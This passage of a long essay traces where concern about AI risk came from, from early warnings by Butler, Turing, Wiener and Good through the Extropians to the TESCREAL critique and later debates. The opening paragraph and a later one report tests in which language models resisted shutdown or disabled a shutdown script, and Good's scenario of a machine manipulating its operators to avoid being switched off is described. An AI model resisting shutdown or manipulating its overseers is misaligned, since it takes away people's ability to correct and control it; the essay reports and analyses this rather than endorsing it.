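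The argument's central claim, that a system pursuing a task has a reason to stop people from interrupting it, survived, but the demand for near-certainty did not. Most engineers would call it a great improvement if a model resisted shutdown in one run out of 1,000 instead of 97 per cent of runs, but over 10,000 runs that model would almost certainly resist at least once. This hardly matters when a language model is solving exercises, but it would matter a great deal for the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind, where one failure might leave no chance to correct it. The test also doesn't show whether a model wants to survive or has simply learned to finish what it starts, though if the 2015 argument is right, the second could be just as dangerous.

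### Where the concern stands in October 2026

Heads of AI companies now voice this concern in public, but governments have mostly responded with voluntary measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of AI progress, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September President Trump, who had promised never to "stifle" AI, signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord's title includes "Super Intelligence", a term that many machine learning researchers had avoided ten years earlier. New York's RAISE Act, a binding law on the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, according to WXXI News. The Foresight Institute now gives grants for AI safety, including work on brain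 emulation, computer security and cooperation between AI systems, and it still supports research on longevity and molecular nanotechnology.

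## Would concern about AI have arisen without this literature?

Popular histories say that the fears about AI that company heads now voice began on a single mailing list, the Extropians'. In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, the novelist and journalist Jon Evans (2022) writes that a "teenage supergenius" joined the list, and that this "odd seed" led, "via Harry Potter", to effective altruism, the AI risk movement and Bitcoin. (The supergenius is Yudkowsky, who later wrote very popular Harry Potter fan fiction about clear thinking.) A speaker at the start of *The AI Doomers* (Mills, Warner and colleagues, 2025), an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, goes further and says that ChatGPT, superintelligence and AI risk all descend from the Extropians.

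These histories are right that the Extropians mailing list was early. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a LessWrong post based on the archived messages, reports constant surprise at how much of the modern debate members had already covered in 1996. But this doesn't show that everyone who made the same arguments later got them from the list.

The histories also simplify events. Roughly Daily's *To be what you want to be* quotes the writer Jules Evans as saying that the list had only about 100 people, but the public archive has messages from some 2,000. The podcast plays Yudkowsky's talk "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion" as a sample of his early enthusiasm, and dates it to 2001 or 2002. He gave that talk at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, more than three years after he had decided that his own AI designs would have killed everyone. Effective altruism also had other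 sources. Its founders began with global poverty, and took much of their inspiration from the philosopher Peter Singer's essays on famine.

The strong claim also conflates three questions with different answers: who first thought of the danger, who founded organisations to work on it, and who convinced most of the people who worry about it today.

### The warnings came first

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, published a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophe. When a reader doubted that the timeline was worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that it could show how often people reach these conclusions independently, and reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

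The English writer Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and would become the inferior race. He called for the destruction of every machine, which went further than the relinquishment Bill Joy proposed, though readers still disagree about how serious Butler was.

Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said people should expect them to take control, and mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

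Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that a fast machine might finish its work before slower humans realised they should stop it. He concluded that people had better be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This is a concise statement of the alignment problem, written at least 20 years before the literature this report covers.

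I. J. Good wrote about machine intelligence both before and after his famous paragraph of 1965. In 1959 he wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or extermination, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained why nobody should rely on being able to switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, choose well-paid older men who didn't fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In 1982 he suggested building the machine first and then asking it to solve ethics, since philosophers hadn't come close in 2,500 years. Yudkowsky made almost the same argument in 1997 and also gave the figure of 2,500 years.

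Marvin Minsky's best-known warning is that a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The warning is known today mainly because Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit him with it in their AI textbook. Of the five, Minsky is the least independent of this literature, because he belonged to the circles this report describes and gave one of his warnings in the afterword to Vinge's *True Names*.

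Less famous writers made other parts of the argument. In 1966, Cade predicted that major nations would hand control to intelligent machines for fear that rivals who had already done so would dominate them, until a single authority ruled the Earth. He anticipated both Drexler's arms race, twenty years before *Engines of Creation*, and Bostrom's singleton.

So others had the idea before the Extropians. But the timeline is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it looks, because Turing had read Butler and Good had worked with Turing. Muehlhauser also knew which ideas he was looking for, and anyone who searches a century of books for passages that resemble a modern theory will find some. Wiener's and Good's passages, however, resemble it even without a generous reading.

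### The organisations came from the list

When Good warned about the off switch, he also proposed an association to study ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Nobody seems to have founded the association, and thirty years passed before the Singularity Institute appeared. People who had met on the Extropians' list founded or staffed both that institute and Bostrom's at Oxford, so the popular histories are largely right on this point.

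The failure of Good's proposal is the best reason to think the transhumanists made a difference. Good was a respected statistician who had published the argument, the remedy and a deadline, and professional AI researchers did almost nothing with them. The transhumanists were unusual in expecting the machines within their own lifetimes and in being willing to look foolish.

Others might have raised the concern without this literature. Martin Rees, Britain's astronomer royal, didn't belong to the movement, yet in a 2003 book he gave civilisation only even odds of surviving the century. But when he helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, he did so with Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's essays had convinced. Russell opened a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, some of whose staff had learned of the problem through LessWrong.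 Rees and Russell had their own reasons for concern, but both relied on money that came through transhumanist connections.

Academic histories seem inconsistent because they address different questions. Burden's history traces the arguments, beginning with Turing. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, studied forums, career advice, prizes and donors, and found effective altruists and the rationalist community around LessWrong at the centre of the field.

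### What people remember

Muehlhauser's own story supports both sides, because the argument that convinced him was Good's, from 1965, but he read it on LessWrong, a site that Yudkowsky had built. In *My Own Story*, part of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he describes losing his evangelical faith, starting a popular blog about atheism and becoming interested in why people reason badly. That interest took him to LessWrong in about mid-2010, where he found Good's paragraph, which he writes "ran me over like a train". He spent a week looking for counterarguments, then a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written, and eventually quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

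David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, believes he was the second person to enter AI largely because he feared human extinction. He had thought AI was pure science fiction until he arrived at Reed College in 2007 and met a fan of Kurzweil, who persuaded him that its creation would be the most important event in history. He still expected it to take about a century. In late 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks, where he saw one program that had just won the main image recognition contest by a huge margin and another that wrote rambling text one character at a time and invented plausible words. He cut his estimate to a couple of decades in an afternoon.

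A reader of Kurzweil introduced Krueger to the subject, and Hinton's results made it seem urgent to him. His worry about what society would do with AI came from a third source, his view of competition. He thought competition already made people work long hours and ignore famines that nobody wanted, and he could imagine it driving them to replace themselves with machines bit by bit.

The evidence that this literature made Dario Amodei worry about AI is weaker than people sometimes suggest. His sister Daniela told Bloomberg Businessweek that he first got interested in AI at college, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*, but she was describing interest in AI rather than fear of it. The dates fit her account, since the book came out in 2005 and he graduated in 2006.

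Dario Amodei says in Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that he studied neuroscience to understand intelligence. He says he also considered AI but thought it wasn't really working, and changed his mind when he saw the results of 2012 and 2013. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) adds that his father's death turned him towards biology, which he found too complex for human researchers alone. It dates his interest in AI safety to his time at Google, about ten years after he read Kurzweil.

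By 2017 Amodei was certainly responding to this literature. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin 2017), he said he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AI couldn't destroy humanity, a fear he associated with Bostrom. But he rejected the view, which he attributed to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this was the likely outcome. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as powerful AI got closer. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to be harmless.

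Other people started with interests less related to AI. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told Mills and colleagues that he had first wanted to help people coordinate better, for instance through new cities that could try out new forms of government.

### Why these accounts prove less than they seem to

People tell these stories years later, when they know how things turned out. Someone who runs an AI company, or works to stop one, has good reason to remember a book that led toward that work and forget the others they read. Daniela Amodei, for example, was recalling what her brother had read about twenty years earlier. The podcast's producers also chose guests with ties to Yudkowsky, so his name was likely to come up.

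There is no comparison group either. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was a bestseller, but nobody interviews the readers who went into other fields. Suppose 40 out of 100 safety researchers had read it as students. If 40 out of 100 engineers in other fields had read it too, the book would not help explain who went into AI safety. If only 10 had, it might, though students who already cared about the far future would have been more likely to read it.

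Surveys should help with this, because they include people who have no memorable story to tell. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 2,000 people involved in effective altruism in 2020. About one in six had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, and about one in eight from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In LessWrong's 2013 survey of more than 1,600 people, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story was one of the most common ways people had found the site, which gives Evans's claim some support.

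Neither survey listed Drexler, Vinge or Kurzweil as an answer, so their books could still have influenced respondents indirectly. If Krueger had answered a similar survey about how he discovered AI, he would have chosen the option for a personal contact, and the results wouldn't have shown that the contact was a Kurzweil fan. The surveys also covered how people found a community rather than why they fear AI, and many effective altruists care mainly about poverty or animals.

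There is even less evidence about how researchers outside those communities became concerned about AI. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. This shows that the concern had spread well beyond LessWrong, but not what led the respondents to it.

### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

The most influential converts of recent years are professors who had spent their careers building AI, and they give reasons of their own.

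Russell's worry is the oldest. In the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, he and Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded. In a public talk in London in 2013, he suggested that success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) traces the problem to ordinary engineering. Researchers build machines to pursue a fixed objective, but people can't write down everything they care about, so a more capable machine does more damage pursuing the wrong objective. His remedy, like Yudkowsky's in 2001, is a machine that stays unsure what people want. He credits Wiener with seeing the problem in 1960, but he had also read the transhumanists, since the 2009 edition of the textbook discusses Yudkowsky's Friendly AI.

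Hinton is the best evidence that concern about AI could have arisen without transhumanism. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He said he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He reached this view by comparing large language models with brains, which he had studied for half a century. The models seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person, with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. They can also share knowledge much faster than people, who have to pass it on in sentences. If 10,000 copies of a model each learn something different, every copy can have all of that knowledge.

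Yoshua Bengio is harder to classify, because he had heard the arguments years before he accepted them. Krueger, who was his student in Montreal, recalls that after *Superintelligence* came out, Bengio said people worried because they "read too much science fiction", and sent his research group an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI. Krueger objected, and 66 replies followed, 11 of them from Bengio. Around that time, Bengio also argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. He changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, explaining that human-level AI now seemed possible within years or a few decades, and that he feared for his children and grandchild.

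The arguments alone didn't persuade Bengio in the 2010s, even from a student he respected enough to answer eleven times, but a working chatbot later did. The same is probably true of most people who started to worry after 2022, many of whom have never heard of the Extropians, though nobody has surveyed them.

The older network still shaped what the newcomers did next. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Bengio and Russell signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated the statement, which Hinton and Bengio both signed. Without those organisations, each professor might have done no more than give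 interviews warning about AI.

Krueger also thinks that *Superintelligence* made the discussion happen earlier. By his account, nearly all AI researchers found the press coverage annoying and engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. He saw this firsthand, but he had also taken a side in the argument. Progress in neural networks would have eventually raised the same questions.

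Without these books and mailing lists, alarm about AI might have started even later than 2023, because the literature also affected how fast AI arrived. Kurzweil's forecasts and Yudkowsky's introductions both helped DeepMind get started, and Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might do with DeepMind. If those companies had started later, or not at all, the models that frightened Hinton might have come later too. In that case, most of the warning would have been missing, but there would also have been somewhat less hurry to build AI.

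## Do these origins count against the concern?

Transhumanists founded the first organisations to work on the danger of AI and raised much of the early money, though others had feared AI before them. Some critics treat this history as a reason to distrust the concern. People often judge a claim by its source, and sometimes they are right to. When scientists who work for a tobacco company report that smoking is harmless, a sensible reader discounts the report before looking at the data.

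### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known criticism of this kind comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) introduced "TESCREAL", an acronym Torres had coined for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists hope to spread new kinds of minds through space. "Rationalism" here means the community around Yudkowsky's essays.

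Gebru and Torres published their joint paper in 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises how they connect AGI with eugenics:

1. Francis Galton and later eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others.
2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. From the 1990s, genetic engineering gave their successors hope of improving people within a single generation.
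3. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or share its members, and their ideas now drive the race to build AGI.

Historians confirm much of the early part. Bell and Taillandier write in *Cosmos-Politanism* that in the interwar years the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wanted eugenics to prevent the birth of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent" of the population. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Haldane also attacked eugenicists who used biology to justify racial and economic inequality. He was a socialist, so someone could use the same history to call AGI a socialist project. Bostrom starts his own history much earlier, with a desire for new capacities "as ancient as our species itself".

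The link from eugenics to AGI is weaker. Computer scientists were trying to build machines with general intelligence in the 1950s, long before the Extropian movement. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about who revived that goal after 2000 and who funded it, since DeepMind found its first investor through Yudkowsky.

They also argue that the old eugenicists' prejudices are still common in these circles, and point to an obsession with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence they consider racist. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) describes coming across a 1996 email in which Bostrom claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in January 2023.

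Such attitudes matter because a small group has greatly influenced what people mean by "AI safety". *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the humanity these movements promise to save leaves out Black and marginalised people. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a related charge, that elites worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI they would be likely to suffer themselves. A billionaire is unlikely to go to jail because of a face recognition error, but he would die with everyone else in an extinction. This may well explain why rich donors fund research on extinction and neglect other harms, but it doesn't show that the risk of extinction is unreal.

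The paper's best technical argument, which does not depend on eugenics, is that nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because engineers test a product against a specific job. Gebru and Torres therefore want narrower systems with a defined purpose. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree that nobody can vouch for a fully general machine. But Gebru and Torres also accuse companies of calling themselves safety organisations while building unsafe products and concentrating power. *Whose Safety?* adds that fear of an apocalypse makes people want to build AGI first, which fairly describes Yudkowsky's plan in 2000.

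### Becker's book and the comparison with religion

The science journalist Adam Becker attacks the promises as well as the people who make them. According to Hachette UK's page for his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), technology billionaires want trillions of people to live in space, practically immortal and served by superintelligent AIs. Becker finds these visions wildly implausible and often immoral. He also thinks talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from bias, misinformation and energy use, and he writes scornfully of Silicon Valley's leaders and "their kept futurists".

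His most persuasive point is that humanity's greatest problems are mostly "social problems, requiring social solutions". If the world grows enough food and people still starve, more intelligence may not help. This counts against the hope that a superintelligence would solve these problems, but much less against the fear that it would do harm, because a machine that couldn't persuade governments to share food might still help someone design a weapon.

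Both quotations come from *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković 2026), a very hostile review by an astronomer. Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it, which he compares to buying insurance against vampires. But Becker can consistently want to restrain companies because of the harm they might do while attempting the impossible. Alchemists, for example, never turned lead into gold but inhaled a lot of mercury. Ćirković also notes that Becker, who complains about futurists supported by patrons, had a grant from a rich man's foundation, but neither man's funding is evidence of what machines will be able to do.

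Other scholars read belief in the singularity as a form of religion. Gebru and Torres point out that its believers expect paradise if AGI shares our values and doom if it does not. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that these two stories make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, whether or not it is feasible, and justify leaving control of it to a few people. *ASI as the New God* (2024) focuses more on the public, who might come to treat a machine's statements as infallible. It recommends teaching critical thinking and making AI systems more transparent. Even Broderick, a sympathetic insider, wondered whether the new millennium would bring neither the Apocalypse nor the Parousia (the second coming of Christ) but "some secular mix of both".

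This resemblance proves little, because a surgeon who says that an operation will save you and that you will die without it also offers salvation or doom. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* uses a better distinction, the philosopher Karl Popper's, between technological predictions, which concern what will happen if people take certain steps, and prophecies, which concern what will happen whatever people do. The paper places the singularity on the border between the two. Kurzweil's law is closer to prophecy, since he expects the curve to continue through wars and depressions. Good's argument is closer to technological prediction, because it begins with somebody building an ultraintelligent machine. The warning in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also closer to technological prediction, even if it is overconfident.

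### Do these people belong together?

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the word "TESCREAL" groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is to blame for the deaths of people it could have saved. Brennan admits that the two men share several premises, including that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread to the stars. But Republicans and Democrats would also seem alike to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections. The word can help an outsider notice the shared premises, but it misleads when critics assume that anyone who accepts one of the seven views accepts them all. An effective altruist, for example, may fear AI and have no wish to live for ever.

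Critics of transhumanism have noticed these divisions too. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls it "a distinctly schismatic discourse" in which Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict Max More's central beliefs. Ćirković is another example of division, since he defends transhumanism and research on existential risk but dismisses fear of extermination by AI as nonsense. He argues that new forms of life needn't wipe out older ones, since simple cells flourished after complex cells evolved. But evolution has examples of both outcomes, as humans have driven many species to extinction.

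Torres often argues that longtermists would sacrifice living people for the sake of trillions who might be born later. Brennan replies that the real disagreement is about facts, and simple arithmetic supports this. If AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 million lives, which is alarming even without counting future generations. At 1 in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and the risk could be a priority only if we count the trillions who might be born later. Most people who work on AI risk think the chance is much closer to 1 in 10. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to Yudkowsky's policy.

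### When an origin is evidence

Galton also developed the idea of correlation, which statisticians of every political opinion still use because anyone can check that it works. So a bad origin can't make an idea false. It can still be evidence against the idea, as with the tobacco scientists, if the group it came from would have believed it whether or not it was correct and nobody outside the group has good reasons to believe it.

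Suppose you give a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, then learn that a group of clever people believes it. If they are three times as likely to believe it when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25 per cent. If they would believe it either way, the odds stay at 1:9. Learning that their belief has a suspicious origin therefore takes you back to 10 per cent, and you need evidence about the claim itself to go lower.

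The Extropians hoped superintelligence and assemblers would save them from death, so they probably would have expected both whether or not either was coming. They were also an unusual group. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes them as anarchists who wanted to avoid taxes, planned an offshore utopia and accused the US Food and Drug Administration of "safety fascism". People who thought all this absurd had little reason to join, so the members' shared opinions about the future were not independent. Their failed forecasts of 1995 are what you would expect from such a group. They argued fiercely about how fast AI would improve, but More, one of the main doubters, was still sure that human-level machines would come. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds that today's forecasters also mostly take it for granted that AGI is on the way, whether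 they expect it to be a blessing or a curse.

The belief that these machines were dangerous is harder to explain as wishful thinking. People who treated optimism as a principle and regulators as enemies had no obvious wish to discover a danger that might require regulation. When they reported one anyway, they were speaking against their own interests, like tobacco scientists who report that smoking kills. But fear could also be appealing, because it could make a programmer's project seem like the most important work in the world. Yudkowsky's early fear of nanotechnology, for example, supported what he already planned to do.

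Gleiberman is more suspicious. Her working paper on effective altruism describes the turn from technological optimism to safety as part of a strategy for influencing policy, pursued by people who still wanted the same technologies. Effective altruists may well have found safety easier to promote. But Yudkowsky had changed his mind in 2002 and the movement began in 2009, so its strategists cannot have invented the change.

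Some of the early forecasts also count in the group's favour. Shane Legg expected learning methods to improve as computing power and data grew, and he wrote down his forecast for human-level AI before the boom in neural networks. His forecast is better evidence than a date alone because he gave a reason for it, and the reason has held up so far. A date alone would prove little, since if thirty people each name a different year in the next thirty, one of them may be right by luck. The community also became much less worried about nanotechnology between 2008 and 2020, which would not have happened if its members had believed in the danger regardless of evidence.

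The concerns about AI and molecular manufacturing differ most in how much support they have from outside transhumanism, and the concern about AI has more. Wiener and Good warned about machines with the wrong goals before the movement existed, and Hinton became alarmed by comparing language models with brains. Researchers have since watched models disable a shutdown script. This evidence supports several steps of the argument about AI without relying on transhumanists, though it doesn't establish that AI will kill everyone or that an intelligence explosion would be fast.

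The concern about molecular manufacturing has much less independent support. Living cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but chemists disputed whether Drexler's assemblers were, and nobody has built one. Even Joy's warning, the most famous from an outsider, was not very independent, because he got much of his alarm from Kurzweil and from rereading Drexler. A reader who gives no weight to what the Extropians thought still has good reasons to worry about AI, but few to worry about assemblers. Both concerns have the same origin, so if that origin were enough to discredit one, it would discredit the other equally.

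### More's Proactionary Principle

Max More set out the optimists' answer in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), basing his rule largely on discussions at an online conference that the Extropy Institute held that February. He called the freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity", and wanted anyone who proposes a restriction to count the benefits it would prevent as well as the harm. His first targets had little to do with AI. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) presents the rule as a reply to opponents of stem cell therapy and longer lives. Not everyone at the conference opposed all restrictions. Robert Freitas, one of the main speakers, had called for a moratorium on self-copying machines that forage in the wild.

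The part that matters most for AI is the rule that regulators should deal with "known and proven threats" before "hypothetical risks", wording that Econlib (2007) quotes with approval. This rule is sensible for food additives, because scientists can study the people who ate them, but it works badly for extinction, which remains hypothetical until it happens.

A later version of *The Proactionary Principle* partly fixes this. It still puts immediate threats before distant ones and certain threats before uncertain ones, but it also puts irreversible harm before temporary harm. Extinction by AI is uncertain but irreversible, so these rules conflict. In the same passage, it favours whichever measure has the highest expected value, which could resolve the conflict. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than now occur each year from all causes.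 Someone could therefore accept More's principle and still want strict limits on AI.

### The old members argue again

On 9 January 2026, More and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online with Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, who had chaired the 2004 conference. Peter Voss, another veteran of the Extropians' list, introduced them. Mindplex published an account by a writer who says he is firmly pro-AI.

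More stressed the risk of not using AGI. Everyone alive is going to die of ageing or something else, he argued, and AGI could help to prevent it. A rough calculation shows how much delay this argument can rule out. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would end all of those deaths at once, a year's delay would cost 60 million lives. The delay would still save lives overall if it cut the chance of extinction by more than:

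60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

If AGI has only an even chance of ending those deaths, the figure is about 0.4. This counts only people alive now. More's argument is therefore strong if extra years would do almost nothing for safety, and weak if they would help even slightly. Delay would do even less harm if cryonics works.

Yudkowsky answered that engineers can't see how today's language models work, so a superintelligence built with the same methods would kill everyone. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would call it a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. His certainty is unusual among people who share his fear. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of his 2025 book, reports wide agreement among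 AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but more disagreement about whether humanity would die out.

Other speakers preferred to rely on several imperfect safeguards. If five safeguards each stop 90 per cent of accidents, and they fail independently, only one accident in 100,000 gets past them all. This approach works well for airlines, but it is less reassuring against a machine that searches for gaps, because a trick that defeats one safeguard may defeat the others too. Mindplex's writer objected that other people are also black boxes and we manage to live with them. But no single person is powerful enough to kill everybody else, and the debate was about a machine that might be. Vita-More said "We're not aligned" about the speakers themselves, who had known each other for decades.

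### Hope and alarm from the same books

People who want AI built faster also draw on some of the same writing. According to Torres, Andreessen described himself for a while on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", and in his 2023 manifesto for faster progress he honours Kurzweil and treats talk of existential risk as an enemy. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want to speed AI up, imagine futures that are "more or less identical". The futures may be alike, but the two groups disagree about whether humanity will survive to see them. An objection to the case for caution based on these shared origins would also apply to the case for speed.

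Historians have begun to explain how one literature could lead to both. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence since the 1960s. She found three partly conflicting ideas of how people would bring about the posthuman future. In one, individuals are free to remake themselves without limit. In another, markets combine knowledge that no planner could have. In the third, people try to add up everyone's interests over the very long term. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* also describes a range, from utopias to warnings of catastrophe.

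These starting points lead to different fears. Someone who values individual freedom or trusts markets will worry most about a government that forbids experiments. For someone who adds up interests over millions of years, extinction is by far the largest possible loss, and it grows the better they expect the future to be. Bell and Taillandier show how far More and Bostrom diverged as a result. More wanted to do without the state, while Bostrom argued that markets would provide too little protection for people who don't exist yet, and that preventing the destruction of humanity could justify violating a nation's sovereignty.
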